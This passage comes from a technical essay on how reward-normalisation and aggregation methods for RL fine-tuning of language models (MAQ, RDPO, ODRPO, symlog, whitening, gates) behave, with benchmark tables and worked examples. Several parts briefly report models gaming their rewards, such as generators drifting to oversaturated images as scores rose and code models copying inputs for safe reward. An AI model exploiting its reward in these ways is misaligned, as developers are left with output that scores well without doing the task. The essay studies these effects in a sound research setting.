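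When a component has only two values, the gap between them fills the whole range. With the assumed endpoints, one correct response among sixteen gets 1.86 and each of the fifteen failures gets −1.86. As in Dr. GRPO, the difference between a pass and a fail is the same however many responses pass.

If all scores in a group tie, the gaps sum to zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Bai and colleagues don't say what their trainer does in that case, but setting the advantages to zero would be the natural choice.

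They also don't say how they handle an IQR of zero, which occurs whenever more than three quarters of the batch has the same score. This could easily happen with a length score once the model has learned to be brief. The usual remedy is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, but that pushes MAQ towards even spacing. Suppose a group has length scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.2. On the raw scale, 0.9 lies 88% of the way from the worst score to the best. After MAQ with a denominator of 10⁻⁸, it lies only 53% of the way, so a slight overrun is penalized almost like a moderate one.

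### Does MAQ spread the update more evenly?

Besides the largest share of a group's absolute advantage held by one response, which they call "advantage domination", Bai and colleagues measure "effective participation". With pⱼ as the share of response j, it is

1 / (G × Σⱼ pⱼ²)

Participation is 1 when all responses have equal shares and 1/G when one response has the entire share. In all four task types of the training run, MAQ gave lower domination and higher participation than GDPO's z-scores.

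On component A, z-scores give a domination of 0.50 and a participation of 0.59, while MAQ gives 0.36 and 0.70. But the MAQ values add up to −1.01 instead of zero. When their mean is subtracted, response 3 again has exactly half of the total, and participation falls to 0.51, below the 0.59 for z-scores.

Adding one constant to every advantage in a group, which shifts the group's mean, adds noise but doesn't change the update on average, because a model can't make all its responses more likely at once. Bai and colleagues' formulas normalise over the batch at the end but don't subtract each group's mean. In groups with one outlier or one success, part of the measured improvement may therefore come from the shifted values and not from a more even comparison between responses.

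### RDPO's experiments

The training run mixed four kinds of task:

- mathematics, with scores for correctness and length
- programming, also with correctness and length
- instruction following, with a rule-based check and a rubric score
- general writing, with length, rubric and preference scores

RDPO applies MAQ to each component, whitens the results to reduce the overlap between correlated components, and adds them up. The trainer also lowers the length and preference scores of responses that fail the main task. The next section covers whitening and these score reductions.

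Bai and colleagues first tested the parts on a smaller model of the same family. The first two columns of results below cover instruction following and competition mathematics, the next two cover open-ended prompts from ArenaHard v2, and the last three cover programming.

| Method | IFEval | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard, hard | ArenaHard, creative | FullStackBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
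| Before training | 72.64 | 59.58 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 55.57 | 82.93 | 77.84 |
| GRPO | 76.52 | 60.21 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 55.87 | 82.93 | 77.78 |
| GDPO | 78.56 | 58.54 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 55.87 | 83.54 | 77.25 |
| MAQ alone | 81.70 | 59.69 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 56.19 | 85.37 | 77.78 |
| Whitening alone | 81.33 | 60.31 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 56.70 | 84.15 | 77.25 |
| MAQ and whitening | 83.55 | 60.42 | 14.4 | 21.5 | 56.91 | 85.37 | 78.51 |

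Replacing z-scores with MAQ improved six of the seven scores, mostly by small amounts. The results have no error bars. On IFEval, the gain of 3.14 points over GDPO is 17 of 541 prompts, and a score near 80% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.7 points. On HumanEval+, the gain is three of 164 problems.

Creative writing scores fell under every method. They fell least with MAQ alone and most with the full combination, from 30.1 before training to 21.5. Bai and colleagues call the two steps complementary, which fits the IFEval results but not the creative writing ones. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) tested whitening on tool calling in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. With three or four reward components, it gave a higher training reward than GDPO but no gain in held-out accuracy.

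The full method then went into LongCat-Flash. The table gives eight of the 14 results, in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 86.14 | 89.46 | 90.39 |
| GuideBench (guidelines) | 87.81 | 84.35 | 87.04 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 66.36 | 68.54 | 67.79 |
| WritingBench | 83.17 | 84.12 | 87.63 |
| ArenaHard, creative | 70.60 | 82.50 | 89.00 |
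| ArenaHard, hard | 49.40 | 65.80 | 76.10 |
| FullStackBench (programming) | 65.06 | 67.16 | 66.48 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.68 | 89.02 | 91.46 |

RDPO beat GRPO on 12 of the 14 benchmarks, with large gains in open-ended writing. In creative writing, RDPO beat GRPO by 6.5 points on the large model but lost to it by 4.6 points on the small one. On GuideBench, HumanEval+ and AIME 2024, the untrained model beat both. The large run didn't include GDPO or MAQ alone for comparison, so the gains could come from MAQ, from whitening or simply from putting the components on a common scale.

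### The missing comparison with plain ranks

None of these experiments tests whether the magnitude in MAQ helps. That would take a run with evenly spaced ranks passed through the same normal curve. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, use exactly that transform, though with one reward and not in comparison with MAQ:

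advantageᵢ = Φ⁻¹((rankᵢ − 0.5)/G)

Ranks start at 1 for the lowest score, so five responses get the values −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28, from lowest to highest. Tied responses each get the average of their values, and a group whose scores are all equal gets zeros. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 1.53, while a z-score can reach 2.65 (if the variance is computed by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size G).

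For right-or-wrong scores, the normal-score transform mainly reduces the extra weight that z-scores give to groups where most responses get the same result. With z-scores, a right response scores 3.02 above a wrong one when one of eight responses is right, and 2.00 above when four are right. With normal scores, the gaps are 1.75 and 1.53.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to answer questions about images. Their full method also changes how much credit each token gets, but one ablation leaves that change out.

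| Method | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.11 | 76.20 | 48.82 |
| Normal scores of ranks | 65.31 | 77.58 | 52.76 |
| Full method | 68.67 | 80.60 | 56.58 |

The rank step alone scored 0.2 to 3.9 points higher than GRPO, though the GRPO figures come from another paper's runs. The full method scored lower than GRPO on two other benchmarks, by 3.7 points on ZeroBench and by 11 on WeMath, where it also scored below the untrained model. Chen and colleagues ran no ablations on those two benchmarks, so either part of the method could be responsible.

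### Splitting a grade into levels

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, keep distances in a different way. Their method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization, is for scores that a judge model gives on a scale from 1 to 10. It turns each grade into ten yes-or-no scores, "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on up to "at least 10". A response with a grade of 6 passes the first six levels and fails the rest. The trainer normalises each level separately within the group and adds the results:

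advantageᵢ = Σₖ wₖ × (passᵢₖ − μₖ)/Nₖ

Here passᵢₖ is 1 if response i reaches level k and 0 otherwise, and μₖ is the share of the group that reaches it. The divisor Nₖ is either the standard deviation √(μₖ(1 − μₖ)), as in GRPO, or the mean μₖ, as in a variant called MaxRL. The weights wₖ can all be 1. A level contributes nothing if all responses reach it or none do.

One grade is then worth 1/Nₖ, which depends on how many responses reach level k. Suppose five responses get grades of 4, 4, 4, 6 and 8. Two responses reach levels 5 and 6, and only one reaches levels 7 and 8.

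| Method | Lead of grade 6 over grade 4 | Lead of grade 8 over grade 6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| ODRPO, standard deviation | 4.08 | 5.00 | 1.2 |
| ODRPO, mean | 5.00 | 10.00 | 2.0 |
| ODRPO, standard deviation, Gini weights | 10.14 | 10.13 | 1.0 |

Only the ratios matter, because the trainer later rescales the advantages over the batch. Dividing by the mean gives twice as much weight to the two grades that only one response reached. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them less extra weight, and gives the same extra weight to levels that almost every response passes.

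The Gini weights in the last row are √k × (0.1 + 4μₖ(1 − μₖ)). The factor √k gives more weight to higher grades, and the second factor is largest for levels that about half the group reaches. In this example, the Gini weights cancel the extra weight for rare levels almost exactly. A variant called Gini-median also reduces the weight of levels below the group's median grade.

Patel and colleagues prove that with three or more grades, ODRPO follows the gradient of a single objective, while plain GRPO doesn't. In large groups, the version of ODRPO that uses the standard deviation and equal weights maximises the sum over levels of (2/π) × arcsin(√Pₖ), where Pₖ is the probability of reaching level k. The arcsine curve is steepest when Pₖ is close to 0 or 1, which explains the extra weight there. They note that normalising over the batch or using the Gini-median weights breaks this guarantee. All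 their experiments normalise over the batch.

### A noisy grader

The method is meant to address inconsistent judges. Patel and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had the judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grade every response 16 times. They measured agreement among the 16 gradings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the resulting rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The median was 0.614, and they suggest that stable training needs at least 0.9. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because eight responses from one model are often about equally good.

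Suppose the correct grades are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, but the judge mistakenly gives the last response a 10. Under GRPO, the error reduces the value of one grade point from 1.34 to 0.40, so the differences between the other four responses shrink by 70%. Under ODRPO with the standard deviation and equal weights, those differences don't change, because the same number of responses still reaches levels 4 and 5.

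ODRPO protects the comparison between the other responses, but it gives a false top grade more influence than a z-score would. Only the wrongly graded response reaches levels 6 to 10, and it earns 2 points for each. It ends up with half of the group's total absolute advantage, and that total rises from 6.9 to 23.5, so the group also counts for more in the batch.

### ODRPO's results

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for one epoch on UltraFeedback prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows the average score across FACTS (factual accuracy about a given document), AlpacaEval and IFEval.

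| Model and divisor | Plain | ODRPO, Gini | ODRPO, Gini-median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard deviation (GRPO) | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mean (MaxRL) | 0.445 | 0.458 | 0.460 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard deviation (GRPO) | 0.442 | 0.448 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3-4B, mean (MaxRL) | 0.438 | 0.448 | 0.452 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 14.8% on FACTS and 7.5% on AlpacaEval. Both are relative gains over MaxRL for the larger model, and the FACTS gain is a rise from 0.142 to 0.163. Averaged over the benchmarks, the best variant improves on its baseline by 1.5% to 3.3%, or 0.7 to 1.5 points. On IFEval, the larger model did worse with ODRPO than with plain MaxRL. The scores have no error bars, so a one-point difference could be chance.

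With equal weights and the standard deviation as divisor, the larger model averaged 0.478, above the Gini version and close to the best variant. Most of the gain therefore comes from splitting the grade, and little from the weights.

Another test cast doubt on the idea that ODRPO works by limiting noise. Patel and colleagues graded each response up to 32 times and used the most common grade. On AlpacaEval, plain MaxRL rose from 53.2% with one grade to a best of 54.6% with 16, while ODRPO with Gini-median weights rose from 57.2% with one grade to 59.8% with 32. If noise in the grades were the main problem, repeated grading should have helped MaxRL more and narrowed the gap. Changing the relative value of the grades may matter more than limiting noise.

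### When a large gap should count for more

ODRPO also has a version for continuous scores. It treats every possible threshold as a level, so each response leads the next lower one by the gap between their scores divided by Nₖ for the thresholds in that gap. With the standard deviation as the divisor, response 3 in the running example leads response 1 by 7.25 on component A. That is 73% of the distance between the best and worst responses, the same as in the raw scores, so this version does not compress them.

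Dividing by the mean stretches the top further. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same formula, apart from a constant factor, from the aim of maximising the average log-probability of exceeding a random threshold. At each threshold, the responses above it share one unit of credit equally. The advantage therefore rises from one sorted response to the next by

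(rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ)/(G − j)

before the trainer subtracts the group mean. The lowest gap in a group of five counts for a quarter of its size and the highest gap counts in full. On component A, response 3's lead grows to 90% of the range.

This emphasis can help when the reward is a reliable measurement. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was the speed-up, or zero if the rewrite was incorrect. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO learned to copy the input, which safely earns a reward of 1. Their method reached an average reward of 2.92. The best of 1,024 samples was on average 7.7 times as fast as the input with their method, and 0.98 times as fast with GRPO.

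In a test on text mazes, the method beat GRPO only when the starting model almost never found a shortest path. In a task that required clicking the right part of a screen, a single sample was about as accurate as one from the related method RLOO, and the gain came from drawing several samples.

All of these rewards are measured directly. An isolated high value in a learned preference score is more likely to be an error, and the same formula would give it a larger reward than any other transform covered so far would.

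### The symmetric log curve

Game-playing agents use a simpler compromise that needs no sorting. The symmetric logarithm, or symlog, is

symlog(x) = sign(x) × log(1 + |x|)

The signed logarithm, sign(x)·ln(1 + |x|), keeps the order and sign of the scores, barely changes values near zero and compresses large positive and negative values. Scores of 0.1, 3 and 300 become 0.095, 1.39 and 5.71, and −100 becomes −4.62. Unlike a sigmoid, it has no upper limit, so doubling a large score still adds about 0.69 to the transformed value. For positive scores it equals the upper branch of the Inada Reward Transformation with γ = 1 and a threshold of 0.

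MAQ uses the same log(1 + x) curve but applies it to the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. Symlog, however, depends on where zero is. Adding 4 to every score of component A shrinks the distance between the best and worst responses after symlog from 2.08 to 0.69, which cuts the component's influence to about a third. A developer would therefore have to subtract a reference reward before applying symlog, as with a sigmoid.

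Hafner and colleagues introduced symlog in the agent DreamerV3. Its networks learn to predict the symlog of large quantities, and the agent converts the predictions back with the inverse function, sign(x) × (exp(|x|) − 1), so it still maximises the original returns.

Applying symlog to the reward itself changes the goal. An even chance of 0 or 8 points averages 4 points, more than a certain 3 points, but the average symlog is 1.10 for the gamble and 1.39 for the certain reward.

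Evidence on symlog comes from its use in prediction. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* added it to PPO's critic and tested it on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. Without reward clipping, symlog greatly improved the Atari scores. With clipping, or in the control tasks, whose returns already lie between 0 and 1,000, it did slightly worse than plain PPO. PPO with all of DreamerV3's techniques and no clipping recovered most, but not quite all, of the performance of PPO with clipping.

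For each transform of component A, the next table shows how much of the distance between the best and worst responses lies between response 3 and the next best, for the original score of 3 and for 300.

| Transform | Response 3 scores 3 | Response 3 scores 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced ranks | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MAQ (β × IQR = 1) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Symlog | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Raw scores or z-scores | 0.73 | over 0.99 |
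| Continuous ODRPO, standard deviation | 0.73 | over 0.99 |
| Continuous ODRPO, mean | 0.90 | over 0.99 |

MAQ and symlog leave similar spacing within this group. Symlog keeps differences in spread between groups, as long as the trainer doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation afterwards. MAQ removes those differences, giving every component a similar range in every group.

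## Adding transformed components: weights, ties and severe errors

Every transform so far acts on one component at a time, and the trainer then adds the results. A common scale does not guarantee a sensible total, because it does not determine how heavily to penalize a severe error, how much a tiny difference should count, or what a weight means.

### Rare disasters

Suppose two policies are scored on a single component. Policy P's responses always score 0. Policy Q's responses score +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, so its average score is −9.1. The table gives each policy's average under each of several transforms. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid use a reference of 0, and the Inada curve has its threshold at 0 and a slope of 2 below it. The last column shows how often Q could score −100 and still have a higher average than P.

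| Reward | Average for P | Average for Q | Higher | Q stays ahead up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0 | −9.1 | P | 1.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.69 | −10.28 | P | 0.4% |
| Inada curve | 0 | −19.4 | P | 0.3% |
| Symlog | 0 | 0.16 | Q | 13% |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.66 | Q | 32% |
| Clipping to [−1, 1] | 0 | 0.8 | Q | 50% |
| Win rate against P | 0.5 | 0.9 | Q | 50% |

Q scores higher under the bounded transforms because they make a loss of 100 about as large as a gain of 1. Symlog is unbounded, but it shrinks −100 to −4.6, so Q still scores higher at this disaster rate. P scores higher under the log-sigmoid and the Inada curve because they stay almost linear at the low end.

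Quantiles match the win rates if the reference responses come from P and a tie counts as half a win. QRPO counts ties as full wins, which puts P ahead, but only because all of P's responses tie with each other.

Ranking within a group also favours Q. If half the responses in a large group come from P and half from Q, GOPO's rank values average −0.8 for P and +0.8 for Q. The worst response in a group gets −2 whether it scores slightly below the next one or 100 points below it.

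Z-scores are linear within a group, but they also favour Q when groups are small. Suppose a model behaves like P half the time and like Q half the time, and the trainer samples eight responses per prompt. About two thirds of the groups contain no disaster, and in those groups z-scoring stretches the gap between 0 and 1 to about two standard deviations. In the other groups, the disaster gets a z-score no lower than −2.65, and the z-scores for 0 and 1 are almost equal. Over all groups, Q responses average +0.49 and P responses average −0.49, so training moves the model towards Q. P gets the higher average only in groups of more than about 32. If the trainer subtracts the group mean but divides by one constant for all groups, P gets the higher average at any group size.

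Whether the −100 should be discounted depends on where it comes from. Bounded transforms usefully discount it if it is a reward-model error, but if it stands for a dangerous medical answer, they teach the model to take the risk.

### Noise stretched to full size

Ranks and z-scores also magnify differences that are too small to matter. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage". In training image generators, reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images for the same prompt. One reward model in the paper's tests pushed the generator towards oversaturated colours, and another towards unnaturally dark images, while the scores kept rising.

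Their remedy is a model that compares the images in a group pair by pair, with each image's share of wins as its reward. They argue that this helps because win rates spread across the range from 0 to 1. But GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any extra spread. If the pairwise verdicts are consistent, the win rates are just ranks. If eight images are equally good and the verdicts are random, GRPO still scales the win rates to a standard deviation of 1. The method scored 5.84% higher overall on the paper's own benchmark, but that gain more likely comes from the model ordering images better than from the wider spread.

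As with RLRR's rank bonus, the effect is largest when the main component ties. If the reward is success plus c times a small bonus for progress, and every response in a group fails, c cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so lowering c from 0.1 to 0.001 changes nothing in that group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) formalises this for agents that act over many turns and rarely succeed. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reports the two remedies from that work, which are to stop dividing by the standard deviation or to drop groups in which every response fails. It also examines a risk in implementing the second. Some trainers drop groups whose scores are all equal, but a filter that checks the total score will keep an all-fail group if the bonuses differ slightly.

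GDPO's last division uses the whole batch, so it does not cancel c in this way, but GDPO still magnifies an almost constant bonus.

With a variance floor, the trainer divides by σ or by a minimum value, whichever is larger, which limits the stretching. The tiny constant that most implementations add to σ does not replace the floor, because it only prevents division by zero. For scores of 0.500 and 0.501, adding 0.0001 to σ lowers the z-scores from ±0.71 to ±0.62, while a floor of 0.05 lowers them to ±0.01. The floor is in the component's units, so a developer could set it as a fraction of the component's batch-wide standard deviation.

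Strict ranks always have the same spread, so a floor can't help. A tie threshold, which treats scores closer than some distance as equal, serves the same purpose. With a threshold of 0.25 on component A of the running example, responses 1, 4 and 5 tie, and each gets a rank value of 0.

| Response | Rank value of A, with threshold | Rank value of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
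| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Response 4 now wins, as it did with z-scores, because response 1's lead of 0.2 points on component A no longer counts. For Bradley–Terry scores, the threshold of 0.25 points corresponds to a 56% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. But ties based on a threshold can form chains. With scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the middle score ties with both of the others, but 0 and 0.4 do not tie. Fixed bins, which RLRR uses for length, avoid this but separate close scores that fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

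*STAR-GRPO* (2026) estimates the reliability of each group's scores instead of setting a fixed threshold. It assesses every response in two ways, bases the estimate on both assessments, and shrinks the advantages of groups with unreliable scores. In a medical-reasoning task with a rubric score as the reward, this reduced overclaiming and raised quality as rated by an independent judge. The method detects errors only when the two assessments disagree.

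### Summed ranks are a vote

Adding ranks across components is a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Here the components are the voters and the responses are the candidates. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which used Borda points to compare language models, lists the rule's best-known weakness, which is that the order of two candidates can depend on a third.

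This happens in the running example, where response 4 has a total of 1 and response 3 has 0 without a tie threshold. Response 4 leads by four places on component B, and response 3 leads by three places on component A. Response 2 lies between them on B and below both on A. If the trainer had not sampled response 2, response 4's lead on B would also be three places, and responses 3 and 4 would tie at 0 even though neither had changed.

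Z-scores also depend on the group. Removing response 2 shrinks response 4's lead over response 3 from 0.52 to 0.15. A sigmoid or clip with fixed settings, or a quantile against a fixed reference sample, scores each response independently of the group, so removing one response doesn't change the difference between the totals of two others.

Ranking responses in larger groups makes the outcome depend less on chance, but a component's influence still depends on where the model's responses cluster, and that changes during training. If many responses have nearly the same preference score, a small increase in that score moves a response up many places.

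A Borda winner can also lose to a rival on most components. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. For reward components, the people correspond to components and the colours to responses. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people prefer blue.

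The preference score may already be the outcome of such a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry training, given unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible model, orders responses by their Borda count among the people who judged them. Summing ranks across components is then a second vote that takes the result of the first as one of its inputs.

### Ranks against scores in search engines

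Neither GOPO nor RLRR adds separate ranks for several components, but a related problem arises in search engines, many of which run a keyword search and a search by meaning, then merge the two lists. In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) compared merging by summed ranks with merging by summed scores on nine datasets.

Bruch and colleagues compared two ways of combining the scores from two searches, one of which searched by meaning. Reciprocal rank fusion gives a document 1/(60 + rank) for each list and adds the two values, so the top document in a list gets 1/61 and the second 1/62, however large the gap between their scores. The other method rescales the two scores to a common range and takes a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on the search by meaning. The weighted average gave better rankings, both on datasets that the search model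 had seen in training and on new ones. Bruch and colleagues attribute this partly to its use of the distances between scores, which ranks discard. They also found that a handful of labelled queries was enough to tune the weight, and that rank fusion with tuned constants transferred poorly to new datasets.

This is good evidence that distances between scores carry useful information when nothing is exploiting errors in the scores. It does not settle the question for reinforcement learning, because training pushes a model toward whatever the scores overrate, while documents in a search index don't change in response to the scoring rule. The test therefore barely exercised the protection that ranks give against implausibly high scores.

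### What a weight means after normalisation

Normalising each group makes the exchange rate between components' raw scores vary from prompt to prompt, even when the weights are fixed. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect multiplies the raw score of component k by wₖ/σₖ(x), where σₖ(x) is the component's standard deviation among the responses to prompt x. In the running example with equal weights, the multiplier is 1/1.52, or 0.66, for the preference score and 3.65 for the rubric score. For a prompt where the preference scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, their multiplier is 10.

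For right-or-wrong scores, this matters little in small groups. With four responses, the standard deviation is 0.50 or 0.58 whenever the scores differ. The standard deviation of continuous scores varies much more. The length score in Olaleye and colleagues' experiments ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76, but in groups that tied on format, GDPO stretched the small length differences to a standard deviation of 1.

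Bruch and colleagues showed that, for a single search query, any order produced by a weighted sum of z-scores can also come from a weighted sum of scores rescaled by their range, with a different weight. One new weight works for all queries if the ratio between the two scaling factors is the same for each. The ratio was nearly constant in their data, so the choice of normalisation made little difference. The same check is easy to run in language-model training by logging each component's standard deviation per prompt and seeing whether their ratio is stable.

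Group size affects the relative weights when a developer mixes ranks with raw scores. Subtracting the group mean removes 1/G of each response's own raw score, because the mean includes that share. The average win rate within a group is always one half, however long training runs, so subtracting it removes no such share. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that a win-rate term therefore gets G/(G − 1) times its nominal weight, a factor of 2 in groups of two and 1.14 in groups of eight.

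Even a stable weight may not control how much a model prioritizes a component. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one score for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25. Brevity was so much easier to learn than correctness that the model learned it at almost any weight.

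### Correlated components

If two components rise and fall together, their sum counts the shared part twice. For normalised components, the covariance between the total and component k is

wₖ + Σⱼ wⱼ ρⱼₖ, summed over the other components j

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between components j and k. With three equal weights and a correlation of 0.9 between the first two, the total has a covariance of 1.9 with each of those and 1 with the third, if the third is independent.

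Whitening removes the overlap. It multiplies the normalised components by the inverse square root of their correlation matrix, which makes them uncorrelated, and the trainer then adds them with the chosen weights. For two components with weights a and b, where a is larger, the weight that finally applies to the second is

½ × [(a + b)/√(1 + ρ) − (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)]

As ρ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit. The second component's final weight is negative whenever ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), and the update then rewards the model for lowering that component. With initial weights a = 1 and b = 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. At ρ = 0.98, the final weights are 2.94 and −2.01.

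Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model on school mathematics with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.3 on writing the answer in a set format. Only correct answers could earn the format score, so the two scores had a correlation of about 0.98 at first. Under whitening, the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The correlation soon dropped below the threshold, but its running estimate still included the early steps, so the reversal continued.

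They compared whitening with GDPO on tool calling, using two, three and four reward components. Training reward is the average weighted reward during training, and its maximum differs between rows.

| Components | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, whitening | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
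| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three and four components, whitening beat GDPO on training reward in all ten pairs of runs, but not on held-out accuracy. The four-component accuracy figures come from only two runs per method. The whitening runs also used batch statistics, whereas GDPO uses group statistics. Olaleye and colleagues tested the two changes separately only with two components, so even the gain in training reward may not come from whitening. They advise merging near-duplicate components instead of whitening them.

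Whitening can also leave the balance between components unchanged. Bai and colleagues add their whitened components with equal weights. In that case, if two components have the same variance, whitening only multiplies their sum by 1/√(1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation. Three of the four task types in their training run have two components, so for those tasks whitening probably changed how much each type of task counted more than how much each component did.

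Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that four variants of GDPO failed on a search agent with correlated reward components. Trajectories that searched more supported their answers better but also cost more, so the reward for support and the penalty for cost partly cancelled. However, one run crashed and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against separate normalisation in general.

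### Gates and vetoes

In a weighted sum, a strong component can make up for a weak one, so some developers take the most important requirement out of the sum and use it to determine which other rewards count.

Liu and colleagues do this with conditioned rewards. The model earns the score for component k only if component l reaches a threshold t:

rₖ stays as it is if rₗ ≥ t, and becomes 0 otherwise

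In the mathematics experiment, a short answer earned the length score only if it was also correct. The table shows the results on AIME, in percent. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the problems and exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its answers.

| Length score | Accuracy, GRPO | Too long, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
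| Only for correct short answers | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Only GDPO with the condition beat the untrained model. The condition also made the effect of the weights predictable, since lowering the weight on length steadily produced more overlong answers.

However, a gate creates correlation, so it acts partly as a heavier weight on the main task. If 60% of answers are correct and 50% are both correct and short, the correctness score and the gated length score have a correlation of 0.82. The sum of their z-scores is then 1.82 times the correctness z-score plus 0.58 times the standardized part of the length score that is uncorrelated with correctness. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from that extra weight. The correlation is also well above the level at which whitening reverses a component with a weight of 0.3, so combining gates with whitening is risky when the weights differ.

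A hard gate gives no credit for being nearly right. Verma's search agent earned rewards for a correct answer and for backing it with the retrieved text, and paid penalties for wasteful or malformed searches. With a plain weighted sum, the training score was about 0.50 at step 1,000, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% since step 500. Verma replaced the sum with

reward = f + f × sigmoid(f) × (all other terms)

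where f, between 0 and 1, measures the overlap with the correct answer. The other terms have no effect when f is 0 and a factor of 0.73 when f is 1. According to Verma, this stopped the reward hacking. The penalties pass through the same gate, so a completely wrong answer costs nothing extra however many searches it wastes. And if almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the other terms teach the model nothing.

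Bai and colleagues limit the preference score instead of removing it. They first rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. If the rubric score is below 0.5, they replace the preference score with the smaller of the two scores. The rubric score drops to 0 if the response fails a criterion marked as essential. In the running example, with component A rescaled so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, the rule cuts response 3's preference score from 1 to 0.2. Response 3 falls from first to fourth on component A, and to last place when the ranks are added.

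Under this rule, the reward can jump when the rubric score reaches 0.50. With a preference score of 0.95, a rubric score of 0.49 gives a reward of 0.49, while a rubric score of 0.50 gives 0.95. A small error by the judge near the threshold can therefore almost double the reward. Bai and colleagues report no run without the rule, so its effect is unknown.

Ban and colleagues use a veto in training image generators. Detectors look for known tricks, such as garbled text that nobody asked for or a drift to photorealism when the prompt requests another style. If a detector that applies to the prompt finds one, the trainer changes the preference z-score z to

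z − max(z, 0)

The veto sets a positive detector score to 0 and leaves a negative one unchanged, so the model can't raise its reward merely by satisfying the detector. The alternative is to add the detector's verdict as another component. With the paper's own preference model, the additive version beat the untrained generator in 52.6% of comparisons and the veto version in 63.5%. With a public preference model, the figures were 41.9% and 57.1%.

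But the run without any detectors did as well as the veto, at 64.2% and 58.1%. The veto's wins came more often from clean text and faithfulness to the prompt, and less often from composition and style. Each result comes from a single run. The veto is also mild, because it gives a flagged image a preference z-score of 0, which is the batch average. That image still outranks an unflagged one with a preference z-score of −0.3 if their other scores are equal.

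A veto of this kind would still leave policy Q ahead of policy P. Suppose every Q response earns +1 for preference, and a detector correctly flags the 10% that are disasters. Cancelling the +1 on those responses lowers Q's average to 0.9, still above P's 0. P is ahead only if each disaster scores below −9, because 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. At a disaster rate of 1%, each disaster would have to score below −99.

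The trainer also has to add such a penalty after the group normalisation. Otherwise, z-scoring the penalised rewards within groups of eight stretches Q's small gains back to full size in the groups without a disaster, and training favours Q again.
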